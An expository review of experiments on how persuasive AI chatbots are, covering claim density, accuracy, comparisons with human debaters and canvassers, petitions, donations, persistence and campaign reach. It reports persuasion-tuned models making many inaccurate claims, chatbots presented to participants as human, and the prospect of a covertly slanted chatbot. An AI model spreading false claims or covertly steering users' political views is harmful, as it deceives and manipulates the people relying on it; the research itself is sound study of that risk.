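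A chatbot doesn't need to seem like a machine to persuade people. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, report that the reduction in conspiracy beliefs holds when people perceive the AI as human. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, conclude that their chatbots succeeded despite being perceived as AI.

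A reputation for taking sides makes an AI less persuasive. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, respondents who received the stronger of two treatments found the model 0.31 standard deviations less persuasive and were less willing to let an AI challenge their opinions again.

A chatbot's arguments do not have to be true to persuade people. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) describes four studies in which a model argued for or against a conspiracy theory to people who were unsure about it. The model could move people in either direction, which suggests that participants take claims as facts when they sound like evidence. Afterwards, the researchers had the model correct any false claims it had made.

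### Knowing who the other person is

A chatbot may be more persuasive when it can tailor its arguments to a person's age, party and education. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, found signs of this when they had 900 people debate online against either another person or GPT-4. Some of the opponents received basic personal details about the participant. When GPT-4 had these details, it was more persuasive than a human opponent in 64.4% of the comparisons where the two were not equally persuasive. Without them, it had no reliable advantage over people.

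This doesn't show that the details made GPT-4 more persuasive, because both versions were compared with human opponents. One version can have a reliable advantage and the other an unreliable one even if the difference between them is due to chance. The estimated increase in the odds of greater agreement is also imprecise, with an interval from 26% to 161%.

Hackenburg and colleagues compared personalized and unpersonalized AI in their experiments on British political issues. In the simplest version, the model received the participant's opening rating and written explanation of it. In others, the researchers trained models on conversations that came with up to nine further details, such as age, party and political knowledge. Personalization added an average of 0.43 points (0.22 to 0.64), or about 5%, to an effect of 8.5 points. No single method added more than one point. The Zurich experiment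 on Reddit also found almost no difference between personalized and generic replies.

Participants in the unpersonalized conversations could still type their objections and the model could answer them, so the small gain from personalization does not mean that responsiveness is useless. The experiment measures what a persuader gains from having information about the other person before the conversation starts.

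Knowing a person's reasons may matter more for conspiracy theories than for policy. A persuader can't rebut a theory without knowing which one the person believes, but most people who discuss a tax have heard the same few arguments.

### Facts, stories and moral values

Hackenburg and colleagues also randomly assigned their models one of eight instructions. The basic one was to be as persuasive as possible. Others told the model to present facts and evidence, tell stories, point out that similar people agreed, or argue in the style of a parliamentary debate. One adapted deep canvassing by having the model draw out the person's views before arguing. Another used moral reframing, which bases the case on values the listener already holds, for example by presenting a bus line to a religious voter as a duty to elderly neighbours.

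The prompt for facts moved opinion by 10.6 points and the basic prompt by 8.3. The next best prompt beat the basic one by 1.4 points. The prompts for deep canvassing and moral reframing did significantly worse than the basic one.

Kalla and Broockman had found that door-to-door canvassers' arguments had no detectable effect on immigration attitudes unless the canvassers also exchanged stories with residents. Differences between the studies could explain the conflict. A chatbot can produce dozens of facts in the five minutes a canvasser needs to get through a few. Unlike a canvasser, it can't tell a true story about someone it knows. The canvassing trial also measured opinions days or months later, while the chatbot study measured them immediately. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that their result applies to these strategies as AI carried them out and does not show that they are weak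 in general.

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin et al., 2025) extended the evidence to elections. Before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland, researchers randomly assigned people to chat with an AI that argued for one of the two leading candidates. In the United States, a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, while one supporting Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, the chatbots moved opposing voters by about ten points.

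Even the larger American effect is modest, though it is several times the 0.8 points that Hewitt and colleagues found for one presidential advertisement. Lin and colleagues found larger effects on a Massachusetts ballot measure about psychedelics, which fits the idea that people are easier to persuade on questions they know less about.

The chatbots in these elections mostly used relevant facts and evidence, and they became much less persuasive when the researchers told them not to. Some of their claims were inaccurate, and in all three countries the chatbots that supported right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims than those that supported their opponents.

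### Claims and accuracy

Claim density is the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes in a conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues used GPT-4o to count the claims in 91,000 conversations, and its counts correlated strongly (0.87) with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. Across the eight prompts they compared, those that produced more claims also persuaded more, with a correlation of 0.77, and each additional claim was associated with a further 0.30 points of persuasion. Because there were only eight prompts, the interval for the 0.77 correlation is very wide, from 0.09 to 0.99.

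Claim density accounted for 44% of the explainable variation in persuasion across all experimental conditions, and for 75% among models that the large AI companies had trained themselves.

The researchers randomly assigned the prompts but not the number of claims. An instruction to use facts may also make a model's replies more organised, specific or confident, and any of these could persuade people. The evidence on whether the number of claims affects persuasion is therefore largely correlational, even though it comes from a randomised experiment.

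One result suggests that persuasion depends on more than the number of claims the AI makes. Hackenburg and colleagues tested reward modelling, in which the software writes at least 12 possible replies at each turn and sends the one that a second model predicts will be most persuasive. With smaller, openly available models, this increased persuasion by 2.3 points and added about 1.15 claims. At 0.30 points per claim, the extra claims would explain only about 0.35 points of that gain. The rest may come from replies that better suit the person's last message, or from replies that are more persuasive to people in general.

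The other result comes from Costello and colleagues' experiment, where conversations with short replies contained 17.7 claims instead of 26.2. At 0.30 points per claim, the short replies should have reduced belief by about 2.6 points less than the longer ones. Instead, they reduced it by an estimated 2.7 points more, and the interval (1.5 points less to 6.9 points more) makes the predicted shortfall unlikely. The rate of 0.30 may not apply here, because the two studies used different subjects and models. A chatbot told to be brief may also keep its strongest claims and drop the weak ones.

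Pushing a model to use more facts also made it less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues had a model with web access rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims, and it rated 81% as more accurate than not. The table shows how that share changed for the most persuasive models.

| Model | Accurate claims with the prompt for facts | Accurate claims with other prompts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | 62% | 78% |
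| GPT-4.5, second experiment | 56% | 70% |
| GPT-4.5, third experiment | 72% | 82% |

False claims seem to be a by-product of making many claims rather than a cause of persuasion. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made slightly more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. A persuader may therefore lose little persuasiveness by checking its facts, as long as it still has plenty of them.

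The researchers also estimated that a persuader who combined the best model, prompt and training could shift opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who initially disagreed. Conversations using this combination contained 22.5 claims on average, of which 30% were inaccurate.

Larger models were somewhat more persuasive, by about 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. Differences in later training mattered more. Two versions of GPT-4o of similar size differed by 3.5 points, more than the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power. The more persuasive version also made a larger share of inaccurate claims.

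### AI against laypeople, debaters and canvassers

If information is what persuades, AI should be more persuasive than people, because it can produce information almost instantly while they have to think and type. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* by matching participants in real time with a human persuader or an AI. Each participant rated one of ten British policy proposals from 0 to 100, chatted for a median of 14 minutes and rated it again. Nobody told participants whether their partner was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about a neutral subject. The AI persuaders were commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, all instructed to provide information.

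In the first study, the researchers recruited 132 ordinary online workers as persuaders. They also held a four-round tournament in which 1,154 workers tried to persuade strangers, and invited the best to return. A third group was 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters voted on which policy positions they expected to argue best, and everyone else had to argue the same positions. The third study included 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had held a median of about 10,000 conversations.

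| Persuader | Pay and preparation | Effect compared with a neutral chat, in points | AI's lead, in points (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary online workers | £12 an hour, £10 bonus for the top tenth | 4.7 | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Tournament winners | £24 an hour, four days' notice, three hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Elite debaters | £30 an hour, three weeks' notice, about eight hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
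| Professional canvassers | £140 an hour, a week's notice | 6.9 | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |

Everyone except the ordinary workers also competed for prizes of £250 to £1,000. Tournament winners and debaters earned a further bonus for each conversation, worth £15 multiplied by their effectiveness relative to the AI. This bonus averaged just over £8. Poor motivation is therefore unlikely to explain the AI's lead.

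Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a separate effect for every human persuader in the first two studies, and even the best, at 9.9 points, was four points below the AI. The AI was ahead on all ten policies, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. Among participants who initially opposed a policy, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to a person, depending on the group of human persuaders. The AI's advantage was somewhat larger among participants who knew less about the issue, as would be expected if information explains the advantage.

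In 71% of the human conversations, the persuaders said they had relied more on stories, shared values or attentive listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-based ones. This is weaker evidence than the randomised prompts because the persuaders chose their own approach.

### Coaching the debaters and slowing the AI

In the second study, the researchers tried to close the gap between the debaters and the AI. They invited the debaters back, and 43 returned for about eight hours of coaching. A training tool let them chat with the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions and see how far each of their past conversations had shifted the other person's views. They could also pick any point in an old conversation and see what the AI would have said.

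The coached debaters wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more claims, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could be due to chance (−0.5 to 2.5). They trailed the AI in the same study by 6.0 points before coaching and 4.1 points afterwards. The gap in the table is 4.6 points rather than 6.0 because it compares the debaters with the AI's average over all three studies.

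The researchers also slowed the AI down. In the first study, debaters took about 95 seconds to write an average reply of 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. The constrained version aimed for 51 words and waited about 92 seconds before each reply.

Models don't reliably obey a word limit, so the researchers set a new target every day:

**today's target = (debaters' average − share of data collected × AI's average so far) ÷ (1 − share of data collected)**

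If the debaters averaged 51 words and the AI averaged 60 over the first 40% of the conversations, the AI's target for the rest would be (51 − 0.4 × 60) ÷ 0.6, or 45 words, to make up for the longer replies at the start. The AI's replies actually averaged 55 words overall.

With these limits, the AI was as persuasive as the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, −1.7 to 1.6) and 4.2 points less persuasive than the unconstrained AI. Conversations with the two versions of the AI lasted almost the same number of turns, so extra turns don't explain the advantage of the faster, unconstrained version.

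### Thirty-seven claims against twelve

The unconstrained AI made about 37 fact-checkable claims per conversation and the constrained one about 12. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that this difference explains most of the AI's advantage. They plotted the average number of claims against the average persuasive effect for 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, and a single line accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect between the groups. They used a logarithmic scale for claims, so going from 10 claims to 20 adds about as much persuasion as going from 20 to 40. After adjusting for the number of claims, they found no reliable difference in persuasiveness between AI and human persuaders.

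A fit of 89% is less impressive with 13 averages than with thousands of individuals, because averaging removes most of the variation between people. Groups that differ in how many claims they make also differ in many other ways. Debaters know more and argue better than ordinary workers, and they probably make more claims as a result, so the number of claims may partly reflect skill.

The constrained AI provides the only experimental evidence, but the speed limit changed several things at once. Participants read less text and waited about ten minutes in total for replies. They rated the constrained AI's arguments as weaker and felt they had learned less, each by about 11.8 points, as the information account predicts. They also felt less understood and enjoyed the chat less, though these declines were about half as large, and they found the AI more human. A clearer test would include one AI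 that sent short replies immediately and another that sent long replies slowly.

The debaters' results suggest a further problem. Coaching added about 1.6 claims per conversation, a rise of 54%, so the coached debaters made between four and five. The constrained AI made about 12 but was no more persuasive. If persuasion rises with the logarithm of the number of claims, its lead should have been worth roughly 3.5 points, judging by the gap between the two versions of the AI. Similarly, when Hackenburg and colleagues include the constrained AI in their analysis, people are 1.4 points more persuasive than AI for a given number of claims, though the interval just includes zero (−0.1 to 3.0).

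A debater's claim may therefore be more persuasive than a chatbot's. She may choose it in response to what the other person has just written, or she may have researched better arguments, since she picked the topics and had weeks to prepare.

### Volume and responsiveness

Hackenburg and colleagues offer three reasons why making more claims might be more persuasive. Each claim could add a little, a longer list could be more likely to include the one that matters to a particular person, or people could take the number of claims as a sign of a strong case. A static message could work in all three ways, but only the second gives dialogue an advantage of its own, because a persuader who hears a person's objection can skip claims that don't address it.

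AI conversation partners so far seem to rely more on the number of claims they make than on this kind of economy. They answer what people write but add many other claims, and knowing facts about the person in advance helps them very little. There is less evidence for responsiveness. It consists mainly of the debaters' result, the gains from reward modelling that extra claims don't explain, and the small and uncertain advantage of a dialogue over one tailored message.

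The AI's advantage in volume also comes partly from the debaters having to type, which they did at about 34 words a minute. Someone speaking at an assumed 150 words a minute would say about 240 words in the 95 seconds a debater needed for one reply, close to the AI's 294. The chat software slowed the debaters further by blocking pasting and preventing them from typing while they waited for an answer. A canvasser on a doorstep might therefore lose by much less, although a spoken AI would not have to type either.

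All these conversations were between strangers, and the participants were paid to take part. The AI's lead extended to real donations to charity, but it shrank greatly over the following months. The AI may not have the same lead over friends, doctors or colleagues, whose claims a listener already has reason to trust.

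## Exposure, action and persistence outside paid surveys

In the experiments where AI was more persuasive than debaters and canvassers, researchers paid people to stay in the conversation, which campaigns can rarely do. When researchers and campaigns used advertisements or text messages to invite people to chat, about one in a hundred did. AI can get people to sign petitions and give small sums to charity, but most of its effect on opinion disappears within ten months.

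### Chatbots against campaign videos

Chen and colleagues ran two experiments with 10,417 people to compare a chatbot with what campaigns already use. In the first, the chatbot was about as persuasive as the three-minute video of a teacher. Five weeks later, 3,412 of the participants answered again. On the five-point scale, the chatbot's effect had fallen from 0.363 to 0.206 points and the video's from 0.349 to 0.196, so both kept a little over half their effect. The share of people who supported lower college fees for undocumented immigrants fell faster, from about 13 percentage points above the control group to about 5.

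The chatbot told some participants that it was a human and others that it was an AI, and both versions were equally persuasive. That may be because the participants had already agreed to chat. In Luo and colleagues' study of sales calls, customers who learned that the caller was a machine ended the call sooner, so disclosure may drive listeners away even if it doesn't make the arguments less persuasive.

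The second experiment replaced the teacher with real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds on immigration, transgender rights and the minimum wage. The advertisements and the chatbot raised support by the same amount, but the advertisements did slightly better on the five-point scale, by 0.059 points. The chatbot had no advantage even though only it could answer objections. As with the teacher's video, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of replying.

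### The cost of a persuaded voter

To estimate what would happen outside a survey, Chen and colleagues calculated the cost of each persuaded voter:

**cost per persuaded voter = cost of one exposure ÷ lasting effect of one exposure**

Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of the survey effect would remain if people saw the video as a YouTube advertisement they couldn't skip. The answers ranged from 1% to 60%, with a median of 14%, and Chen and colleagues used the lowest. One per cent of the five-point effect that remained after five weeks is 0.05 points, or one voter persuaded for every 2,000 views. At the practitioners' estimate of $50 per thousand views, that is $100 per persuaded voter.

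For the chatbot, they recruited people in three ways and assumed that one conversation in 20 would win a lasting supporter.

| How they found people | Cost of one conversation | Cost per persuaded voter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Advertisement on Meta's platforms, no payment | $3.68 | $74 |
| Advertisement on Meta's platforms, $1 for chatting | $2.64 | $53 |
| Prolific, a website where people take surveys for pay | $2.39 | $48 |

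The chatbot looks cheaper mainly because the model cuts the advertisement's effect to a hundredth and leaves the chatbot's effect whole, even though, judging by the transcripts, people on Prolific seemed more persuadable, or more willing to engage, than people who came through Meta. If the advertisement kept 14% of its effect, the experts' median, it would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, less than any of the three versions of the chatbot. The five-point figure also comes from the teacher's video, which is several times as long as a normal advertisement. The model therefore doesn't establish which method is cheaper.

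A campaign that talked to all of Prolific's roughly 110,000 active users in the United States would gain 5,500 votes. On Meta, only 0.9% of the people who saw the paid invitation typed at least two statements. Showing the invitation to 130 million adults, about half the US total, would gain roughly 57,000 votes. A month of YouTube advertising could reach 42 million people and gain 21,000 votes at the 1% discount, or about 290,000 at the median discount.

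### Newer models

The 2025 result was consistent with other research at the time. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found insufficient evidence of an overall difference between AI and human persuaders, though results varied greatly between studies. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) later tested seven newer models on 19,145 people and found the chatbots more persuasive than campaign advertisements. On immigration, the chatbots raised support by an average of 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign advertisement.

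Their evidence on the minimum wage is weaker. A technical fault showed participants a blank page instead of the advertisement, so the researchers used its effect from the 2025 study. After adjusting for differences between the two samples, they estimated that effect at 5.9 points, compared with 13.6 for the chatbots. In a second experiment, which had no advertisement, four models argued against each participant's own view and moved opinion by between 11.8 points (Grok 4) and 18.7 points (Claude Sonnet 4.5).

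The newer chatbots also wrote much more, with a median of 614 words per conversation in the first 2026 experiment, compared with 258 and 281 in the two earlier experiments, so some of the gain may come from the extra text. An instruction to rely on information, which had been the best prompt in the British experiments, gave no overall benefit here. It helped Claude and Grok a little but cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 points to 11.0, so its value seems to depend on the model.

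The researchers also had a model rate the conversations from the second experiment for ten persuasion strategies. Opinion shifted most in conversations where the chatbot urged a concrete step, such as calling a state representative. The use of sources and numbers had no clear link to opinion change. A chatbot may suggest a concrete step only once the other person seems to agree, so the advice may not have caused the shift.

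The 2026 study contradicts the earlier finding that chatbots are only as persuasive as advertisements once people are paying attention. If the advantage of about 50% on immigration lasted, it would lower the $53 in the table to about $35. But Chen and colleagues measured opinions only immediately after the conversation and did not estimate the cost of finding people to talk to, so the problem of reach remains.

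### Texting voters in 2026

Campaigns have begun to try this on real voters. Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026, the group Defend Our Courts texted people it had identified as undecided and invited them to ask questions of a virtual assistant that favoured the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor. According to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026), more than 1.1 million people received the texts and over 10,000 responded, about 0.9%, which is the same share as in the Meta test. Taylor won easily, but her win is not evidence that the assistant helped, because there was no randomly chosen group of voters who received no texts.

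Companies that sell the service report similar numbers. Javaid (2026), in *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, quotes Marty Santalucia of the firm Vector Political as saying that 5% to 10% of people respond and that 10% to 20% of those exchange ten or more texts. Together, these rates imply that 0.5% to 2% of recipients have a long conversation. Santalucia also said that his firm had sent 2.5 million texts and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one for every hundred texts. He has a commercial interest in these figures, and they don't measure whether the conversations changed anyone's mind.

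A person almost always writes the opening text, and AI takes over when a voter responds, so it can improve answers only for voters who reply. Jessica Alter, whose organisation Tech for Campaigns helps Democrats with digital marketing, told Javaid that political texting worked until campaigns overused it, and that rescuing channels people already hate is not the best use of AI. Campaigns in California and North Dakota must also say in the first message if the recipient is talking to a virtual assistant, which could lower the reply rate further.

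Low reply rates also make a field trial difficult. If 1% of voters reply and the conversation moves them by 13 points, the difference between the whole groups is only 0.13 points. Broockman and colleagues calculate that detecting it would take more than four million surveys. A placebo conversation would solve most of this. The campaign could text everyone the same neutral invitation and randomly connect those who reply to either the persuasive assistant or one that discusses something else. They calculate that about 500 people would then be enough to detect a 13-point effect, far fewer than replied in Wisconsin, though a smaller effect would require more.

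### Signing and giving

Changing people's opinions helps a campaign mainly if they then act on them. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, electoral reform and the treatment of pigs. Participants first chatted with an AI for about seven minutes, and the control group discussed a neutral subject. To sign, they had to open a separate website, enter their name and email address and agree to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition.

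The conversation raised petition signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second. In the first study, participants also gave the organisation 4.9 percentage points more of a bonus payment. These are large effects for a short chat, though signing takes little effort and the request came straight after the conversation.

The versions of the AI that most increased support for the petition did not collect the most signatures. The correlation between the effect on support and the effect on signing was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and prompt in the first study, and 0.18 across the eight persuasion strategies in the second. Neither correlation is distinguishable from zero, but the second is based on only eight strategies, so by a standard calculation its true value could lie anywhere between about −0.6 and 0.8.

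The individual strategies provide firmer evidence. In the first study, prompting the AI to give information about the issue moved support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for other prompts, but signing rose by similar amounts, 12 and 13 points respectively. In the second, the information prompt was among the best at changing attitudes but the worst at collecting signatures (see table).

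| Strategy in the second study | Increase in signing, in points |
| --- | --- |
| Free choice among all the strategies | 23.7 |
| Plan when, where and how to act | 21.2 |
| Build up from small commitments to a pledge | 20.6 |
| Give facts about the issue | 16.2 |

Even the weakest strategy had a substantial effect, so choosing the right technique matters less for a campaign seeking signatures than for one trying to change opinions.

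Hackenburg and colleagues' explanation is that the AI changed attitudes mainly among people who did not yet support the petition, and raised signing mainly among people who did. For example, a bus rider who already favours the new line needs only a request and a convenient moment to sign, while a driver first needs a reason to support it. Phone calls can likewise raise turnout without detectably changing vote choice. The large effects on signing are therefore weak evidence that AI can get opponents to act against their earlier views. The attitude experiments could also fail to show how well AI mobilises people who already agree.

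### Donations to Save the Children

The professional canvassers who were less persuasive than AI on policy questions normally raise money for charity, so Hackenburg and colleagues also tested canvassers on fundraising. They recruited 18 from the same firm, AppcoUK, which had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Participants had a typed conversation of about ten minutes with a canvasser or with Claude Opus 4.6, which tried to show what a donation would achieve. They then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity.

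Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence and the AI raised them by 21.3 pence. The difference was 14.7 pence, or 14.7% of the bonus (interval 11.3 to 18.1). Six more people in every hundred gave something after talking to the AI than to a canvasser, but the larger difference was in how much the donors gave.

The canvassers normally work face to face, so the medium was unfamiliar to them. The stakes were also far lower than in their usual work. The firm's totals for Save the Children come to about £36.50 per donor, while participants here were dividing £1 that the researchers had just given them. The result shows that the AI's advantage extends beyond answers on a rating scale, but not that AI would raise three times as much on a doorstep or by monthly direct debit.

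### Five to ten months later

In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues contacted all their participants again. In the policy experiments, 2,782 people responded, most of them about ten months after their conversation. This is the longest follow-up so far on how the effects of a conversation with AI fade.

| | Immediately | After 5 to 10 months (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI's effect, in points | 12.9 | 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3) |
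| Human persuaders' effect, in points | 7.3 | 0.4 (−1.1 to 1.9) |

The AI's lead over people shrank from 5.6 points to 1.5 (0.5 to 2.4). About 14% of the AI's effect remained, compared with about 5% of the human effect, though the human figure is too uncertain to show that AI's effects fade more slowly. When participants received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months after the conversation, those who had talked to the AI donated only 1.4 pence more than those who had talked to a canvasser (−2.2 to 5.0), and neither group donated detectably more than the control group.

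The researchers had not registered this follow-up in advance, and about three in ten of the original participants did not return. But return rates were similar for the AI and human groups, and the AI's lead remained in checks for uneven dropout. Even a small remaining effect also makes it less likely that participants had only said what the researchers wanted to hear.

Deep canvassing kept a larger share of its much smaller effect on immigration policy, though over a shorter period.

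### Multiplying reach, effect and persistence

The three quantities combine by multiplication:

**lasting supporters = people targeted × share reached × immediate effect × share of the effect that remains**

Suppose the campaign for the bus tax targets a million voters. The example uses the figures from the 2025 study. Everybody sees the advertisement, but its effect falls from 13 points to 0.13 because people pay less attention at home than in a survey. Only 0.9% of voters chat with the AI, but the effect on them is the full 13 points. In both cases, 38% of the effect remains after five weeks.

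| | Advertisement | AI conversation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Voters targeted | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Share reached | 100% | 0.9% |
| Immediate effect among those reached | 0.13 points | 13 points |
| Share remaining after five weeks | 38% | 38% |
| Supporters gained | 500 | 450 |

The advertisement and the chatbot gain almost the same number of supporters, although the chatbot is a hundred times as persuasive for each person it reaches. If the advertisement kept 14% of its survey effect, it would gain 7,000 supporters. A chatbot that was 50% more persuasive would gain 675, while raising the reply rate from 0.9% to 2% would gain 1,000 with the same chatbot. If the chatbot's effect then fell to the 1.9 points in the September follow-up, it would gain about 170 supporters from the 9,000 people who had chatted. No comparable figure exists for the advertisement.

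*For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, an essay by Ben Tappin, argues that most studies measure how much a message persuades each person who sees it, while its impact on a population also depends on how many people see it. Audience size varies far more across digital content than the effect on each viewer does, so a campaign can usually gain more by reaching more people than by improving its argument.

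### When people start the conversation themselves

Everyday chatbot use removes the problem of reach because voters start the conversation. Hundreds of millions of people use general-purpose chatbots every week. According to Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters*, recent surveys find that 10 to 15 percent of Americans use them to learn about elections. That would be about 26 to 39 million adults, while the Meta advertisement would have produced about 1.1 million conversations if it had reached half the country.

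These chatbots are not normally meant to win votes, but a company, or someone who gains control of its system, could make one favor a side without telling users. People might not notice. Participants in the debater experiments were poor at telling when a persuader's claims were false, and users in Stanford's test of a nonpartisan AI voter guide considered it accurate, trustworthy and unbiased. Such trust is useful when deserved, but it would presumably also help a slanted guide.

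Hackenburg and colleagues list the effect of repeated conversations among the questions for future research. In *Dynamic Persuasion*, Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) observe that researchers and pundits have generally accepted both that the effects of partisan media fade quickly after one exposure and that they accumulate over many. The effects of repeated conversations are unlikely to simply add up, since a person who has heard the best arguments once has less left to learn. If the 1.9 points that remained in September did add up, a conversation every month would move a person by 23 points in a year.

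The best available evidence suggests a small effect, since the covert chatbot in Kalla's experiment barely shifted its users' political views over eight weeks. People who use a chatbot for other reasons may give a political aside little thought, whereas participants in most persuasion experiments had agreed to spend ten minutes on a single question.
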